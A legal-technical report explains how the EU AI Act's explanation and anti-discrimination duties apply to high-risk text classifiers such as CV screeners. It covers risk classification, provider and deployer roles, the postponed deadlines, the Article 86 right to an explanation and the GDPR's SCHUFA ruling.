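# Explanation and non-discrimination duties for high-risk text classifiers under the EU AI Act, and how to assess them together

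## What the Act regulates and how a text classifier works

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force in August 2024 and binds companies and public bodies directly, without national implementing laws. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, amended parts of the Act and postponed its strictest rules for permitted uses. Those rules cover "high-risk" systems, many of which work on text, such as software that ranks job applications, helps a court interpret facts and law, or sorts emergency patients by urgency. A high-risk system must be transparent enough for people to interpret its output, and in some cases the person affected can demand an explanation. The company that provides the system must also look for and correct biases that could lead to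 unlawful discrimination.

### Product-safety law with rights added

The Act is primarily product-safety law. *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* (Kaminski and Selbst, 2026) traces its procedure to the New Legislative Framework, which the EU already uses for medical devices, construction products and toys. Before selling a product, the manufacturer carries out a conformity assessment to demonstrate that the product meets the legal requirements. The manufacturer then puts the CE mark on the product and may sell it anywhere in the EU, while national market surveillance authorities monitor it afterwards. The Act states most of its requirements in general terms and leaves the detail to technical standards, which private European standards bodies write. Kaminski and Selbst call this structure of hard law around soft standards a "legal exoskeleton".

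Under Article 1, the Act should improve the internal market and promote the uptake of trustworthy AI, while ensuring a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. Protecting fundamental rights brings non-discrimination into a law whose structure otherwise suits products like toys, and the fit is awkward. The Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. This definition works tolerably for a choking hazard, but Kaminski and Selbst argue that it works much less well for rights, and that a law aimed at reducing risk arguably accepts some remaining harm to rights so that AI can be used at all. Almada and Petit (2025), in *The EU AI Act*, also warn that the combination of product safety and rights protection can fail if it ignores the structural differences between the two traditions. For example, the manufacturer of a CV screener demonstrates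 conformity once, before sale, but discrimination happens later, to a particular applicant at a particular employer.

How much the Act demands depends on the risk class. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview page for the public, counts four:

- **Unacceptable risk.** The Act bans nine practices outright, among them social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces.
- **High risk.** These uses are legal, subject to the bulk of the Act's requirements.
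- **Limited risk.** Specific transparency requirements apply.
- **Minimal risk.** The Act imposes no requirements of this kind.

A system's purpose largely determines its risk class. The Commission gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example of a high-risk use, but the same underlying model would have almost no duties attached if it were used to sort film reviews. The high-risk rules for uses such as hiring apply from 2 December 2027, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

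The Act assigns duties by role, and the European Commission's *Article 3*, part of an online edition of the law, contains the definitions. A **provider** develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, whether or not it charges for it. A **deployer**, such as an employer, court or hospital, uses a system under its own authority for anything other than private purposes. An organisation that builds a tool for its own use is both. A firm that builds a CV screener on top of another company's language model is the provider of the screener. The provider also sets the system's "intended purpose" through its sales material as well as its technical documents, so a claim in a brochure can count. Article 3 uses the phrase **affected person** without defining it, so this report uses the plain meaning, a person about whom someone makes a decision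 with the system's help.

Providers have most of the duties. According to *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA), they must manage risks, examine datasets for bias, and supply technical documentation and instructions that let a deployer interpret the output. Deployers must put competent people in charge of oversight, and some must assess the impact on fundamental rights before they start using the system. Information about how the system works therefore goes first from the provider to the deployer, rather than directly to the affected person.

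In this fictitious example, a software company sells a classifier that reads CVs for the post of care manager, and an employer that runs care homes uses it. The software company is the provider, the employer is the deployer, and every applicant is an affected person, including those who get an interview. The classifier gives each CV a score from 0 to 1 and recommends an interview at 0.50 or above. Its test set contains the CVs of 1,000 women and 1,000 men.

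### From words to a decision

A text classifier takes in a text and returns a category or a score. It first splits the text into **tokens**, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers adjusted during training so that words with similar uses get similar lists. The rest of the model combines these vectors into a result. Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, built a classifier of this kind to screen CVs. They joined the text of each CV to the main facts about the job, such as its title, location and required skills, and trained a neural network on the combined document to predict whether the applicant had received a callback. Callbacks reflect recruiters' past decisions and are at best indirect evidence of who would have done the job well. A model trained on them will reproduce the recruiters'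 habits, good and bad.

In a common design the last step is short enough to write down. Call the vector for the whole text *h*. The model multiplies each number in *h* by a learned weight, adds up the products and adds a constant *b*, and then squeezes the total *z* into the range from 0 to 1:

*z* = *w* · *h* + *b*

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

A total of 0 gives a score of 0.50, a total of 0.4 gives about 0.60, and −0.4 gives about 0.40. Someone has to check whether the score can be read as a probability, for example whether about seven in ten of the CVs that score 0.70 led to a callback.

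The **threshold** turns the score into a decision, and people set it outside the model. If the care-home employer moved it from 0.50 to 0.60, fewer applicants would get interviews even though the model had not changed. A small influence can change the decision only when the score is near the threshold. With the threshold at 0.50, if a phrase adds 0.1 to *z*, a CV at 0.49 rises to about 0.515 and its author gets an interview, while a CV at 0.90 rises to about 0.91 and its author would have got one anyway.

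Developers today commonly build such a system in one of two ways. The first uses an **encoder**, a model, typically from the BERT family, that only turns text into vectors. The developer attaches a small classification layer (the weights and the constant in the formula) and trains both together on labelled examples, which is called fine-tuning. The second is to **prompt a large language model**. The developer writes instructions that list the permitted answers, perhaps adds a few worked examples, and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The model then generates its answer token by token, as it would any other text.

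Valdes Gonzalez (2026), in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, compared the two approaches on four English benchmarks. The encoders matched or beat the language models on accuracy in many cases, at a tenth to a hundredth of the cost and delay. The accuracy result is weak evidence for hiring, because the language models tested, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, now have stronger successors, and sorting film reviews or news stories is very different from judging a career.

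His observations about access matter more to anyone assessing a system. A fine-tuned encoder exposes its raw scores, and whoever holds it can freeze a version and rerun last year's cases. A language model behind another company's interface typically returns only a label, or a proxy for likelihood that cannot be compared across versions, and its behaviour can change when the supplier updates it. It can write "0.62" if prompted for a score, but that number is generated text and is not guaranteed to come from a calculation like the one above, so a threshold of 0.50 means less than it appears to. Running an open-weight language model on one's own machines restores much of the lost access.

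### No column to delete

If the care-home employer kept its applicants' details in a table, the developer could delete the column for sex and check the few other columns that might reveal it, such as part-time work. A CV has no column to delete, because sex shows in details throughout the text, such as a first name, a pronoun, a gendered job title or a period of maternity leave. Origin shows in a surname or a mother tongue, and illness perhaps in an unexplained gap of fourteen months. The job site Jobindex stopped asking new job seekers for their age and gender in September 2021, but *Human, Algorithm, or Both* (2026), a study of bias on that site, still recovered the gender of many users from their first names.

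The obvious remedy is to remove names and everything else that is openly gendered. Parasurama and Sedoc tried this on 709,000 CVs from applicants to eight American IT firms. They first paired men and women with similar experience, degrees and skills, so that a model could not just learn that the two sexes tend to do different jobs. Then they removed one kind of information after another and measured how well a model could still tell the sexes apart. Their measure, AUC, is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen man's CV as "more male" than a randomly chosen woman's. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

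| What they removed | Model | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Word counts | 0.85 |
| Names, e-mail addresses and links | Word counts | 0.78 |
| Also words such as "waitress" | Word counts | 0.75 |
| Also hobbies | Word counts | 0.75 |
| The same as the row above | Neural network (BigBird) | 0.82 |
| Also the 10,000 most telling features | Neural network (BigBird) | 0.72 |
| Also the 40,000 most telling features | Neural network (BigBird) | 0.54 |

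The jump from 0.75 to 0.82 on identical text is worrying because it shows that a model that takes account of context finds traces of sex that word counts miss. The same ability that improves screening therefore also improves detection of sex. Some of the revealing words are easy to explain ("ballet" and "receptionist" for women, "forklift" for men), but nobody would think to put others, like "seamlessly" for women and "virtually" for men, on a list of words to delete. Heavy deletion does eventually work, but once the AUC fell below about 0.7, the screening model got worse at predicting callbacks. Even the 0.54 may overstate the method's success, because Parasurama and Sedoc did not retrain the neural network on the stripped CVs, and a newly trained one might have found new clues.

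That corpus predates CVs written by language models, which contain their own traces of gender. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) combined each of 30 anonymous profiles from a German job-matching service with 40 names, male and female, German and Turkish. They had several language models write a CV for every combination, so only the name differed within each profile. They then deleted the names, neutralised gendered word forms and trained a simple word-based classifier to guess whether the deleted name was male or female. It reached an AUC of 0.900 on ChatGPT's CVs and 0.915 on Gemini's. The strongest clue was *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral German word for a specialist, which the models used more often when the name was a woman's. For men's names, ChatGPT tended to use *Fachmann* and Gemini tended to use *Profi*.

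Guesses about ethnic origin stayed close to chance in the same experiment, with an AUC of at most 0.540 for ChatGPT and Gemini. This is weak reassurance, because the name was the only signal of origin in the input, and real applicants also mention schools, languages and places.

None of this proves discrimination, as Leininger and colleagues point out. A screener might be able to infer an applicant's sex without using it. According to Parasurama and Sedoc, discrimination requires both biased decisions in the training data and a model able to tell the groups apart. Amazon's recruiting tool, which was criticised in 2018, reportedly had both. It did not receive applicants' sex as an input, but it learned from past hiring to favour CVs with words that men used more often, such as "executed" and "captured". Such words are **proxies**, meaning that they correlate with a protected characteristic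 without naming it.

### Two duties and one question

In this report, an explanation is an account of why a system gave a particular output for a particular text, in a form its recipient can use. The field has no settled definition. In *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 practitioners and researchers, who disagreed about what the word covers. They most wanted explanations to be simple and **faithful**, meaning that the explanation reflects what the model relied on. Of those interviewed, 73% reported low satisfaction with the methods they had. A faithful explanation can differ from a **plausible** one, which agrees with the reasons a person would give. The usual technical form is an attribution, a score for each word that estimates how much it contributed to the output.

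The Act's bias duty, as restated in the Omnibus, covers bias that could endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to "discrimination prohibited under Union law". For the CV classifier, discrimination matters most. EU law forbids direct discrimination, which means treating someone less favourably on a protected ground such as sex, ethnic origin, religion, disability, age or sexual orientation. It also forbids indirect discrimination, which means applying a neutral-looking rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without justification. An assessor can compare how often the care-manager classifier recommends the 1,000 women and the 1,000 men. A difference between those rates is evidence to weigh, but it may not amount to discrimination in law.

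A system could meet one duty and fail the other. Suppose the classifier lowers the score for every career break, and a rejected woman is correctly told that her two-year break was the reason. The practice may still be indirect discrimination if more women than men take such breaks. Or the classifier might recommend women and men at equal rates while nobody can find out why a particular applicant scored 0.46.

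The European Commission links the two duties when it explains why the Act is needed. It says that if nobody can find out why a system reached a decision, it becomes hard to assess whether someone was unfairly disadvantaged, and it gives hiring as its first example. This assumes that an explanation would reveal the disadvantage, which is only sometimes true. If a German screener marked applicants down for *Fachkraft*, a perfectly faithful explanation would show the recruiter a harmless-looking word. It is therefore an open question whether one system can meet both duties and whether one assessment can show that it does.

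## Deciding whether a text system is high-risk, who answers for it and from when

The duties to explain and to look for bias apply only to high-risk systems, so an assessor has to classify the system first. The test is in Article 6 of the Act, and the provider applies it to its own product before selling it. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a consolidated text from the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the article as it has stood since July. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) has the fullest set of worked examples. Article 6 gave the Commission until 2 February 2026 to issue the guidelines, but it published the draft on 19 May and took comments until 23 July. The Commission's help page, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, still presents the text as a draft. The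 final version is due by the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026). It will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means.

### Four questions in order

A use that the Act bans outright stays banned, whatever else it might count as. For everything else, the classification comes down to four questions:

1. Is the system a product under one of the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as the law on medical devices, or a safety component of such a product? And does the product need a conformity assessment by an outside body? If both answers are yes, Article 6(1) makes the system high-risk and the other questions fall away.
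2. If not, does the provider intend the system for a use listed in Annex III? The annex names eight areas, among them employment, law enforcement and justice, but only the specific uses listed within each area count. A system with no listed use is not high-risk.
3. If the use is on the list, does the system profile people? If it does, it is always high-risk.
4. If it profiles nobody, does one of the exemptions in Article 6(3) apply? If none does, the system is high-risk.

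The Act puts profiling last, as an exception to the exemptions. Checking for it earlier saves work, because many text classifiers that deal with people will involve profiling and so cannot be exempt. The Act uses the definition in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), under which profiling is automated processing of personal data to evaluate something personal about someone, such as their performance at work, health, reliability or behaviour. An AI system always meets the "automated" part. The European Commission adds that the evaluation must involve some prediction or judgement, so just grouping people by age or sex is not necessarily profiling.

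The care-manager classifier predicts from a CV how suitable a person is for a job. That is profiling on any ordinary reading, so the software company cannot use an exemption. In its own example of a CV-ranking tool, the European Commission relies instead on the weight recruiters give to the ranking. It uses the profiling argument for a different tool that runs background checks on applicants. An assessor can record both profiling and the weight given to the ranking as grounds.

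Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if the provider intends it for any one of the following:

- a narrow procedural task
- improving the result of work a person has already finished
- detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- a preparatory task for an assessment

All four exceptions rest on the idea that the system does not materially influence the decision, and the European Commission reads them narrowly. Converting files, spotting duplicates and sorting documents into fixed folders are procedural tasks, but scoring documents or marking them "useful" and "less useful" is not, because it involves a value judgement. Indexing and searching can be preparatory, but a system that recommends an outcome in a particular case does part of the assessment itself.

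A system can be high-risk even if a human makes the final decision. Human involvement does not change what the system is for, and the European Commission gives it weight only where it helps to show that the system's task is procedural, preparatory or an improvement to finished work. A system can also be high-risk even if each part is harmless by itself. If one module extracts facts from CVs, another compares them with the job and the combined output influences who gets an interview, the modules count as one system. The Commission applies the same rule to AI agents that pass work to each other.

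A provider that relies on an exemption must write down its reasons before the system goes on the market and register the system in an EU database. In July the European Union shortened the registration form but kept both duties. Authorities can ask for the written assessment, and can fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. Buyers can also check the database. If the care-home employer finds its screener registered there as exempt even though the product scores every applicant, the employer should ask the software company why before signing.

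### Hiring, justice and health

The table applies the questions to some fairly clear cases.

| Text system | Where the Act covers it | High-risk? | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks CVs or scores interview transcripts | Annex III, point 4(a) | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Helps a judge interpret facts and law | Annex III, point 8(a) | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Rates the reliability of witness statements for the police | Annex III, point 6(c) | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
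| Estimates for the police, from case files, whether someone will reoffend | Annex III, point 6(d) | Yes, but banned if it relies on profiling alone | 2 December 2027 |
| Sorts emergency calls or emergency patients by urgency | Annex III, point 5(d) | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Assesses for a public authority who is eligible for care | Annex III, point 5(a) | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Suggests a diagnosis from clinical notes | Annex I, as a medical device | Yes, if an outside body must assess the device | 2 August 2028 |
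| Filters hate speech on a social network | Nowhere | No | – |

In **hiring**, the difficult cases are tools that organise applications without explicitly evaluating them. The European Commission exempts software that extracts information from CVs and stores it in a database for recruiters to search. It classifies a recruitment agency's tool as high-risk when the tool searches the agency's CV databases using a recruiter's criteria, such as years of experience and technical skills, and produces a shortlist. But a recruiter who searches the exempt database for "dementia care" and "five years" also gets a list of people, so the distinction probably depends on whether the recruiter or the software selects the candidates. If the software returns every CV that contains the search terms, the recruiter is still choosing. Many search tools instead compare vectors and put the closest match first, which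 means they rank applicants, whatever the vendor calls it. An assessor should therefore check how the tool orders its results.

Job descriptions raise a similar problem. In the European Commission's examples, a system that writes up qualifications chosen by a recruiter is exempt, but one that generates the qualifications itself is high-risk because it helps determine who can apply successfully. Tools that applicants use to tailor their own CVs are not on the high-risk list. The language models that Leininger and colleagues tested left traces of gender in the CVs they wrote. High-risk duties would not apply to a model used only by applicants in this way, even though a high-risk screening system may later process those traces.

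In **justice**, a legal research tool for judges needs an exemption because point 8(a) of the list includes researching the law. In a close parallel from public benefits, the European Commission considers a system preparatory if it gives an official references to the relevant provisions and internal guidelines without analysing the case. By the same reasoning, a tool that finds the provisions on notice periods for a judge could be exempt. If the judge uploads a dismissal letter and asks whether it complies with those provisions, the tool is applying law to facts and no longer qualifies for the exemption. A language model can do both, so a provider who wants the exemption would presumably have to restrict the product itself. A general assistant labelled "research" could still be used for the second task.

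Point 6 covers law enforcement authorities and those who act on their behalf. In the European Commission's view, an accounting firm that uses AI to meet its legal duty to detect money laundering acts on its own behalf, so its system is outside point 6. If the police asked the firm to help with a particular investigation, the same system could fall within point 6 because the firm would be using it for police work. Listing a police tool as high-risk does not make it lawful, since other EU or national law may still forbid its use.

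In **health**, a classifier can be high-risk under either Annex III or Annex I. Annex III covers emergency triage, eligibility for public care, and the pricing of life and health insurance. A classifier that reads clinical notes to support diagnosis or treatment is normally a medical device itself, so it falls under Annex I. Under that annex, it is high-risk only if an outside body must assess it. Manufacturers can usually certify the lowest-risk devices themselves, and a device certified this way does not meet the test in Article 6(1). The Article 6(3) exemptions do not apply under Annex I, even if the classifier performs only a narrow procedural task.

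The Annex I route has had a different limit since July. Under wording added by the European Union, a component used solely for matters such as service efficiency, automation or convenience is not a safety component, provided those aspects are unrelated to safety. However, a component does count if its failure would endanger health and safety. For example, a module inside a certified medical product might read referral letters and send each one to the right department. Its purpose is efficiency, but a mistake could leave a letter about a suspected tumour in the wrong inbox for six weeks. Whether the module counts as a safety component would depend largely on whether the hospital has another check that would catch the mistake, and the new wording does not specify how much a provider may rely on such a check.

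Hate-speech filters on social media are not high-risk, however many people they affect, because Annex III does not list content moderation and the list is exhaustive. Under Article 7, the Commission can add uses only within the eight existing areas, and only if they pose at least as much risk as the uses already listed. Online speech is not one of those areas, so adding general moderation would probably require new legislation. But classification depends on the use, so if an employer ran the same filter over its staff's messages to monitor their behaviour, point 4(b), on managing workers, would apply.

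### When a deployer becomes the provider

Under Article 25, a deployer such as the care-home employer can become a provider in any of these ways:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

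A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original conformity assessment and it either affects compliance or changes the system's purpose. Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.60 would probably not be substantial if the instructions allow it. Retraining the classifier on the employer's own past hires probably would be, unless the software company had foreseen and assessed that kind of retraining.

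An employer can change a system's purpose almost by accident. Suppose the employer cancels its subscription and the personnel department pastes CVs into a general-purpose chatbot, with instructions to score each one from 0 to 1. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reasons that the user decides what such a tool is for and so may take on the provider's obligations under Article 25. The test in the European Commission's draft starts with the vendor's own documents. If they present the chatbot as suitable for nearly everything and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose includes those uses. The chatbot is then already a high-risk system, the vendor is its provider and the employer remains a deployer. Banning hiring uses in the terms of service will not protect a vendor whose own examples promote CV screening. But if all the vendor's documents clearly rule out hiring, the employer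 has changed the purpose and becomes the provider.

The Commission's reading fits the Act better, because the provider sets the intended purpose. Under this reading, an employer also has to check the vendor's sales material as well as the contract to find out its own role under the Act. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may make this easier.

When the provider role passes to someone else, the original vendor stops being the provider of that specific system but must cooperate with the new one. Article 25, as amended, requires the vendor to supply sufficient technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. The vendor owes none of this if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. An employer who ignores that restriction therefore takes on all the provider's duties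 and loses the right to the information it needs to meet them. It would have to rely on an interface that may return only a label to look for bias and document how the system works.

A software company that builds a CV screener on another firm's model is in a stronger position, because Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. Read literally, the rule means that a small company that downloads an open-weight language model for its screener still needs a written agreement with the developer, which it seems unlikely to get.

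### The dates after the AI Omnibus

The high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Annex III list and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk through Annex I. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, and guides written before July 2026 often give those. The European Union postponed the rules mainly because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready. According to the European Parliament's timeline, updated in October 2026, one harmonised standard, on quality management, was published that month, and the rest were still in development.

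An emergency triage system can be both a medical device and a use listed in point 5(d) of Annex III. On a literal reading, the earlier date then applies, because Annex III makes the system high-risk whether or not Annex I also does. The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. The right to an explanation in Article 86 is outside those sections, so its starting date has to be determined separately.

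Older systems may be exempt for much longer. Under the grace period in Article 111(2), the rules apply to high-risk systems on the market before a cut-off date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The European Union explained in July that a provider that lawfully sold even one copy before the cut-off can keep selling the same type and model to new customers without further certification, as long as the design stays the same.

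Sources differ on the cut-off date for the grace period. The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 give it as 2 August 2026, the original starting date for Annex III. The European Union describes the grace period as covering systems already on the market before the relevant provisions apply, which under the new timetable points to 2 December 2027 for a CV screener. A provider that wants to rely on the grace period should check the amended wording of Article 111(2) rather than a summary.

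On that later reading, the software company could launch its CV classifier in November 2027 and still be selling it unchanged in 2032 without ever meeting the high-risk requirements. This would give the company a reason not to fix the classifier. If it discovers in 2029 that the classifier marks women down, retraining might count as a significant design change and trigger the full set of duties, whereas leaving it alone would not. Doing nothing would still carry risks, because EU discrimination law would apply to the employer's decisions. It is also unclear what happens when a screener depends on another company's language model and that company replaces the model, which may change the screener's scores even though its own code stays the same.

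According to the European Commission, providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. This deadline therefore covers a court's research tool or a public hospital's triage system, while a private employer's CV screener can stay outside the rules indefinitely.

For regulated products, some duties may also be limited before they start to apply. The new Article 2(13) requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts by 2 August 2027 specifying which duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 can be limited for systems that are high-risk through Annex I. That range includes Article 10, on data and bias, and Article 13, on transparency towards deployers. Duties can be limited only where the product law already gives equivalent or higher protection and the overall level of protection does not fall. For a clinical-note classifier,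 that condition looks easier to meet for accuracy and patient safety than for discrimination, which is not the main concern of medical device law. Until the Commission adopts the acts, the provider of such a classifier should plan for the full duties.

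## Working out what must be explained, and to whom

The care-manager classifier is high-risk, so the assessor must next establish who can demand an explanation and what it must contain. The Act has several duties to explain, each for a different recipient, and a document that satisfies one recipient may be useless to another. An inspector can work with a description of how the software company trained the model, but a rejected applicant needs a different explanation.

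| Recipient | Who owes it | What the recipient gets | Provision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorities and assessment bodies | Provider | Technical documentation | Article 11 and Annex IV |
| Deployer | Provider | Instructions for use | Article 13 |
| Human overseer | Provider and deployer | A system the overseer can understand and overrule, and the training to do so | Articles 14 and 26 |
| Anyone subject to the system | Deployer | Notice that the system is in use | Article 26 |
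| Affected person, after a decision | Deployer | An explanation of the system's role and of the decision | Article 86 |

For systems on the Annex III list, the duties in the first four rows apply from 2 December 2027. The date for Article 86 is less certain.

### From the provider's files to the recruiter's screen

Article 11 requires the provider to write technical documentation before the system goes on the market and to keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the contents, which include the general logic of the system, the main design choices and the assumptions behind them, what the system optimises for, and the relevance of its parameters. For a simple points system, a complete table could cover the parameters. A language model has billions of them, and a list would not help an inspector, so the provider would have to describe which parts of a CV influence the score and how the provider knows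 this. If the classifier learned from recruiters' past callbacks, that belongs in the documentation too.

Smaller providers may use a simplified form. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, explains that the July amendments extended this option to companies with fewer than 750 employees and a turnover of up to €150 million. These probably include many vendors of recruitment software.

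An equality body can request the technical documentation, although applicants cannot. In July, the European Union rewrote Article 77 so that bodies enforcing fundamental rights, including the right to non-discrimination, can request documentation from the market surveillance authority when they need it for their work. The authority must get it from the provider or deployer if necessary. Documentation written for engineers may therefore be used in a discrimination case.

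Article 13 requires the system to be transparent enough for the deployer, here the employer, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must contain the information needed for this, describe any technical features that help explain the output, and report performance for particular groups where appropriate. Article 13 does not prescribe an explanation technique. Some of its items apply only "where applicable", so a provider whose product has no explanation feature could say that it has nothing to describe, but it would still have to meet the general transparency standard. For the CV classifier, the instructions should at least state what a score of 0.46 means, whether the employer can read it as a probability, and which kinds of CV the classifier handles badly.

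Article 14 is about the person who oversees the system, here a recruiter. The provider must design the system so that the recruiter can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. The design must also help the recruiter stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 26 requires the employer to choose overseers who have the necessary competence, training and authority.

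A recruiter who sees only "0.46, not recommended" has no reasoning to assess. It would help to show that the score is just below the threshold and that a career break lowered it, because the recruiter could then weigh the break against the rest of the CV. But an explanation can also make a bad recommendation look well founded, so the provider should test whether recruiters who see explanations still catch the classifier's mistakes.

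Article 26 also requires the employer to tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system on them, even if the system only assists with the decision. A recital adds that this notice should cover the system's purpose, the type of decision and the right to an explanation. The notice doesn't give reasons for the decision, but without it applicants may never learn that they were given a score they could ask about.

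### Article 86, clause by clause

The right to an explanation was a late addition. The Commission's original proposal regulated companies and gave no individual rights to the people on the receiving end, as AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024) recounts. The text that the European Parliament approved in March 2024 did include such a right. The Commission's online version, the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, sets these conditions:

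- The deployer has taken a decision about the person on the basis of the system's output.
- The system is high-risk and listed in Annex III, except under point 2, which covers critical infrastructure.
- The decision has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way.
- The person considers that this harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

The first condition does not require the decision to rest *solely* on the output, so the right still applies when a person is involved in the decision. If a recruiter reads the CV, considers the score of 0.46 and decides against an interview, the employer still owes an explanation. The employer could claim that the recruiter saw the score but decided on other grounds, and the applicant would struggle to disprove this without the employer's records.

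The second condition excludes many medical uses, because a patient has no claim under Article 86 over a diagnostic classifier that is high-risk only through Annex I. A patient may have a claim if an emergency triage system gave them the lowest priority. The right also does not apply if the provider validly relies on an exemption in Article 6(3).

Losing the chance of an interview may not be a legal effect, but it is very probably a significant one. The GDPR uses almost the same phrase and gives automated e-recruiting as an example. The last condition depends on the applicant's own view, so she does not have to prove discrimination first. This is sensible because she may need the explanation to find out whether there was any.

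If she meets the conditions, the employer must give her "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the "main elements of the decision taken". For the CV classifier, explaining the system's role would cover whether the score was used to filter candidates, rank them or only inform the decision, what the threshold was, and whether a person read the CV and could depart from the recommendation. The employer can leave out minor influences on the decision because the duty covers only the "main" elements. The "decision taken" is the employer's rejection rather than the classifier's score, and the argument over word-level reasons starts from this difference.

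Article 86 sets no deadline or format for the explanation. It also allows exceptions under EU or national law. For instance, a member state might exempt the police from explaining a risk score while an investigation is open.

Finally, the right applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide it. Górski (2026) concludes in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* that Article 86 does not apply to consumer credit scoring, because the Consumer Credit Directive already entitles borrowers to a clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic and risks. That may go too far, since "to the extent" suggests that Article 86 still applies where the other law leaves gaps, for example if the borrower learned how the score worked but not what role it played in the bank's decision.

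### Whether anyone can use Article 86 yet

Under Article 113, the Act has applied since 2 August 2026, except for provisions to which that article gives another date. None of these exceptions mentions Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, outside the postponed sections of Chapter III. On a literal reading, the right to an explanation under Article 86 has therefore applied since 2 August. An unofficial online edition, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, gave that date before the amendments, and the Future of Privacy Forum confirms that the Act became generally applicable on the same day.

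Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, but Article 6(2), the rule that makes the systems in Annex III high-risk, is postponed until December 2027. Until then, there are arguably no high-risk systems for the right to apply to. If the list in Annex III were enough to identify the systems, a tool that merely sorts application files into folders would be covered now and exempt from December 2027, because the exemptions in Article 6(3) are postponed as well. It is hard to believe that anyone intended this. The employer would also owe explanations for more than a year before Article 13 required the software company to provide the information for them.

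The grace period in Article 111(2) is a more serious obstacle. As amended, it covers operators, including deployers, of high-risk systems that were on the market before Chapter III starts to apply in December 2027. It limits how the whole of "this Regulation" applies to them, not just Chapter III. Its only exception for private-sector systems is the ban on certain practices in Article 5, and it does not mention Article 86. On a literal reading, private employers that use a CV screener in use in December 2026 owe no explanation under Article 86 until someone significantly redesigns the product after the cut-off.

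The amended wording also largely resolves the earlier question about the cut-off for existing systems, because it refers to the date Chapter III starts to apply instead of a fixed day in August 2026. *Digital Omnibus AI*, by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, likewise treats the cut-off as having moved with the new deadlines.

A court might resist this result. A grace period makes sense for design requirements because rebuilding a finished product is expensive, but an employer can often explain a decision without rebuilding anything. Legal commentary does not settle the matter. SRD Rechtsanwälte place the postponed requirements in Sections 1 to 3, which leaves Article 86 outside the postponement. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* describes the high-risk rules for Annex III more broadly as applying from December 2027.

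On the most defensible reading, Article 86 has formally applied since August 2026 but will have little practical effect on private deployers until companies launch or redesign systems after 2 December 2027. An employer still has reason to act now, because the GDPR already gives some applicants much of the same right.

### The GDPR and two disputed credit scores

The GDPR entitles people to see the personal data that an organisation holds about them. This duty falls on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. For the CV classifier, the controller is probably the employer. When a decision is automated, Article 15(1)(h) also requires the controller to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the significance and likely consequences of the processing.

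This additional right is tied to Article 22, which covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. Article 22 prohibits such decisions, even if nobody complains, unless they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by a law that contains safeguards, or based on explicit consent. If the controller relies on contract or consent, the person can also demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

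The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has made it much harder for a company to avoid these duties by leaving the final decision to someone else. Its 2023 ruling in *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually called the SCHUFA ruling, concerned a woman, OQ, who was refused a loan after the lender received negative information about her from the German credit agency SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA about her data, it told her the score and outlined its method. It withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets, and added that its customers made the actual decisions.

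If the CJEU had accepted that last argument, OQ could not have got an explanation from anyone. The agency would not have owed one because it had not made the decision, and the lender could not have given one because lenders generally do not know how the score works. The CJEU therefore treated the score as the decision. Calculating a score is an automated decision under Article 22 if another company "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. As MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* points out, the CJEU left that court to establish whether the score had played a determining role in this case. The ruling did not resolve the dispute over trade secrets.

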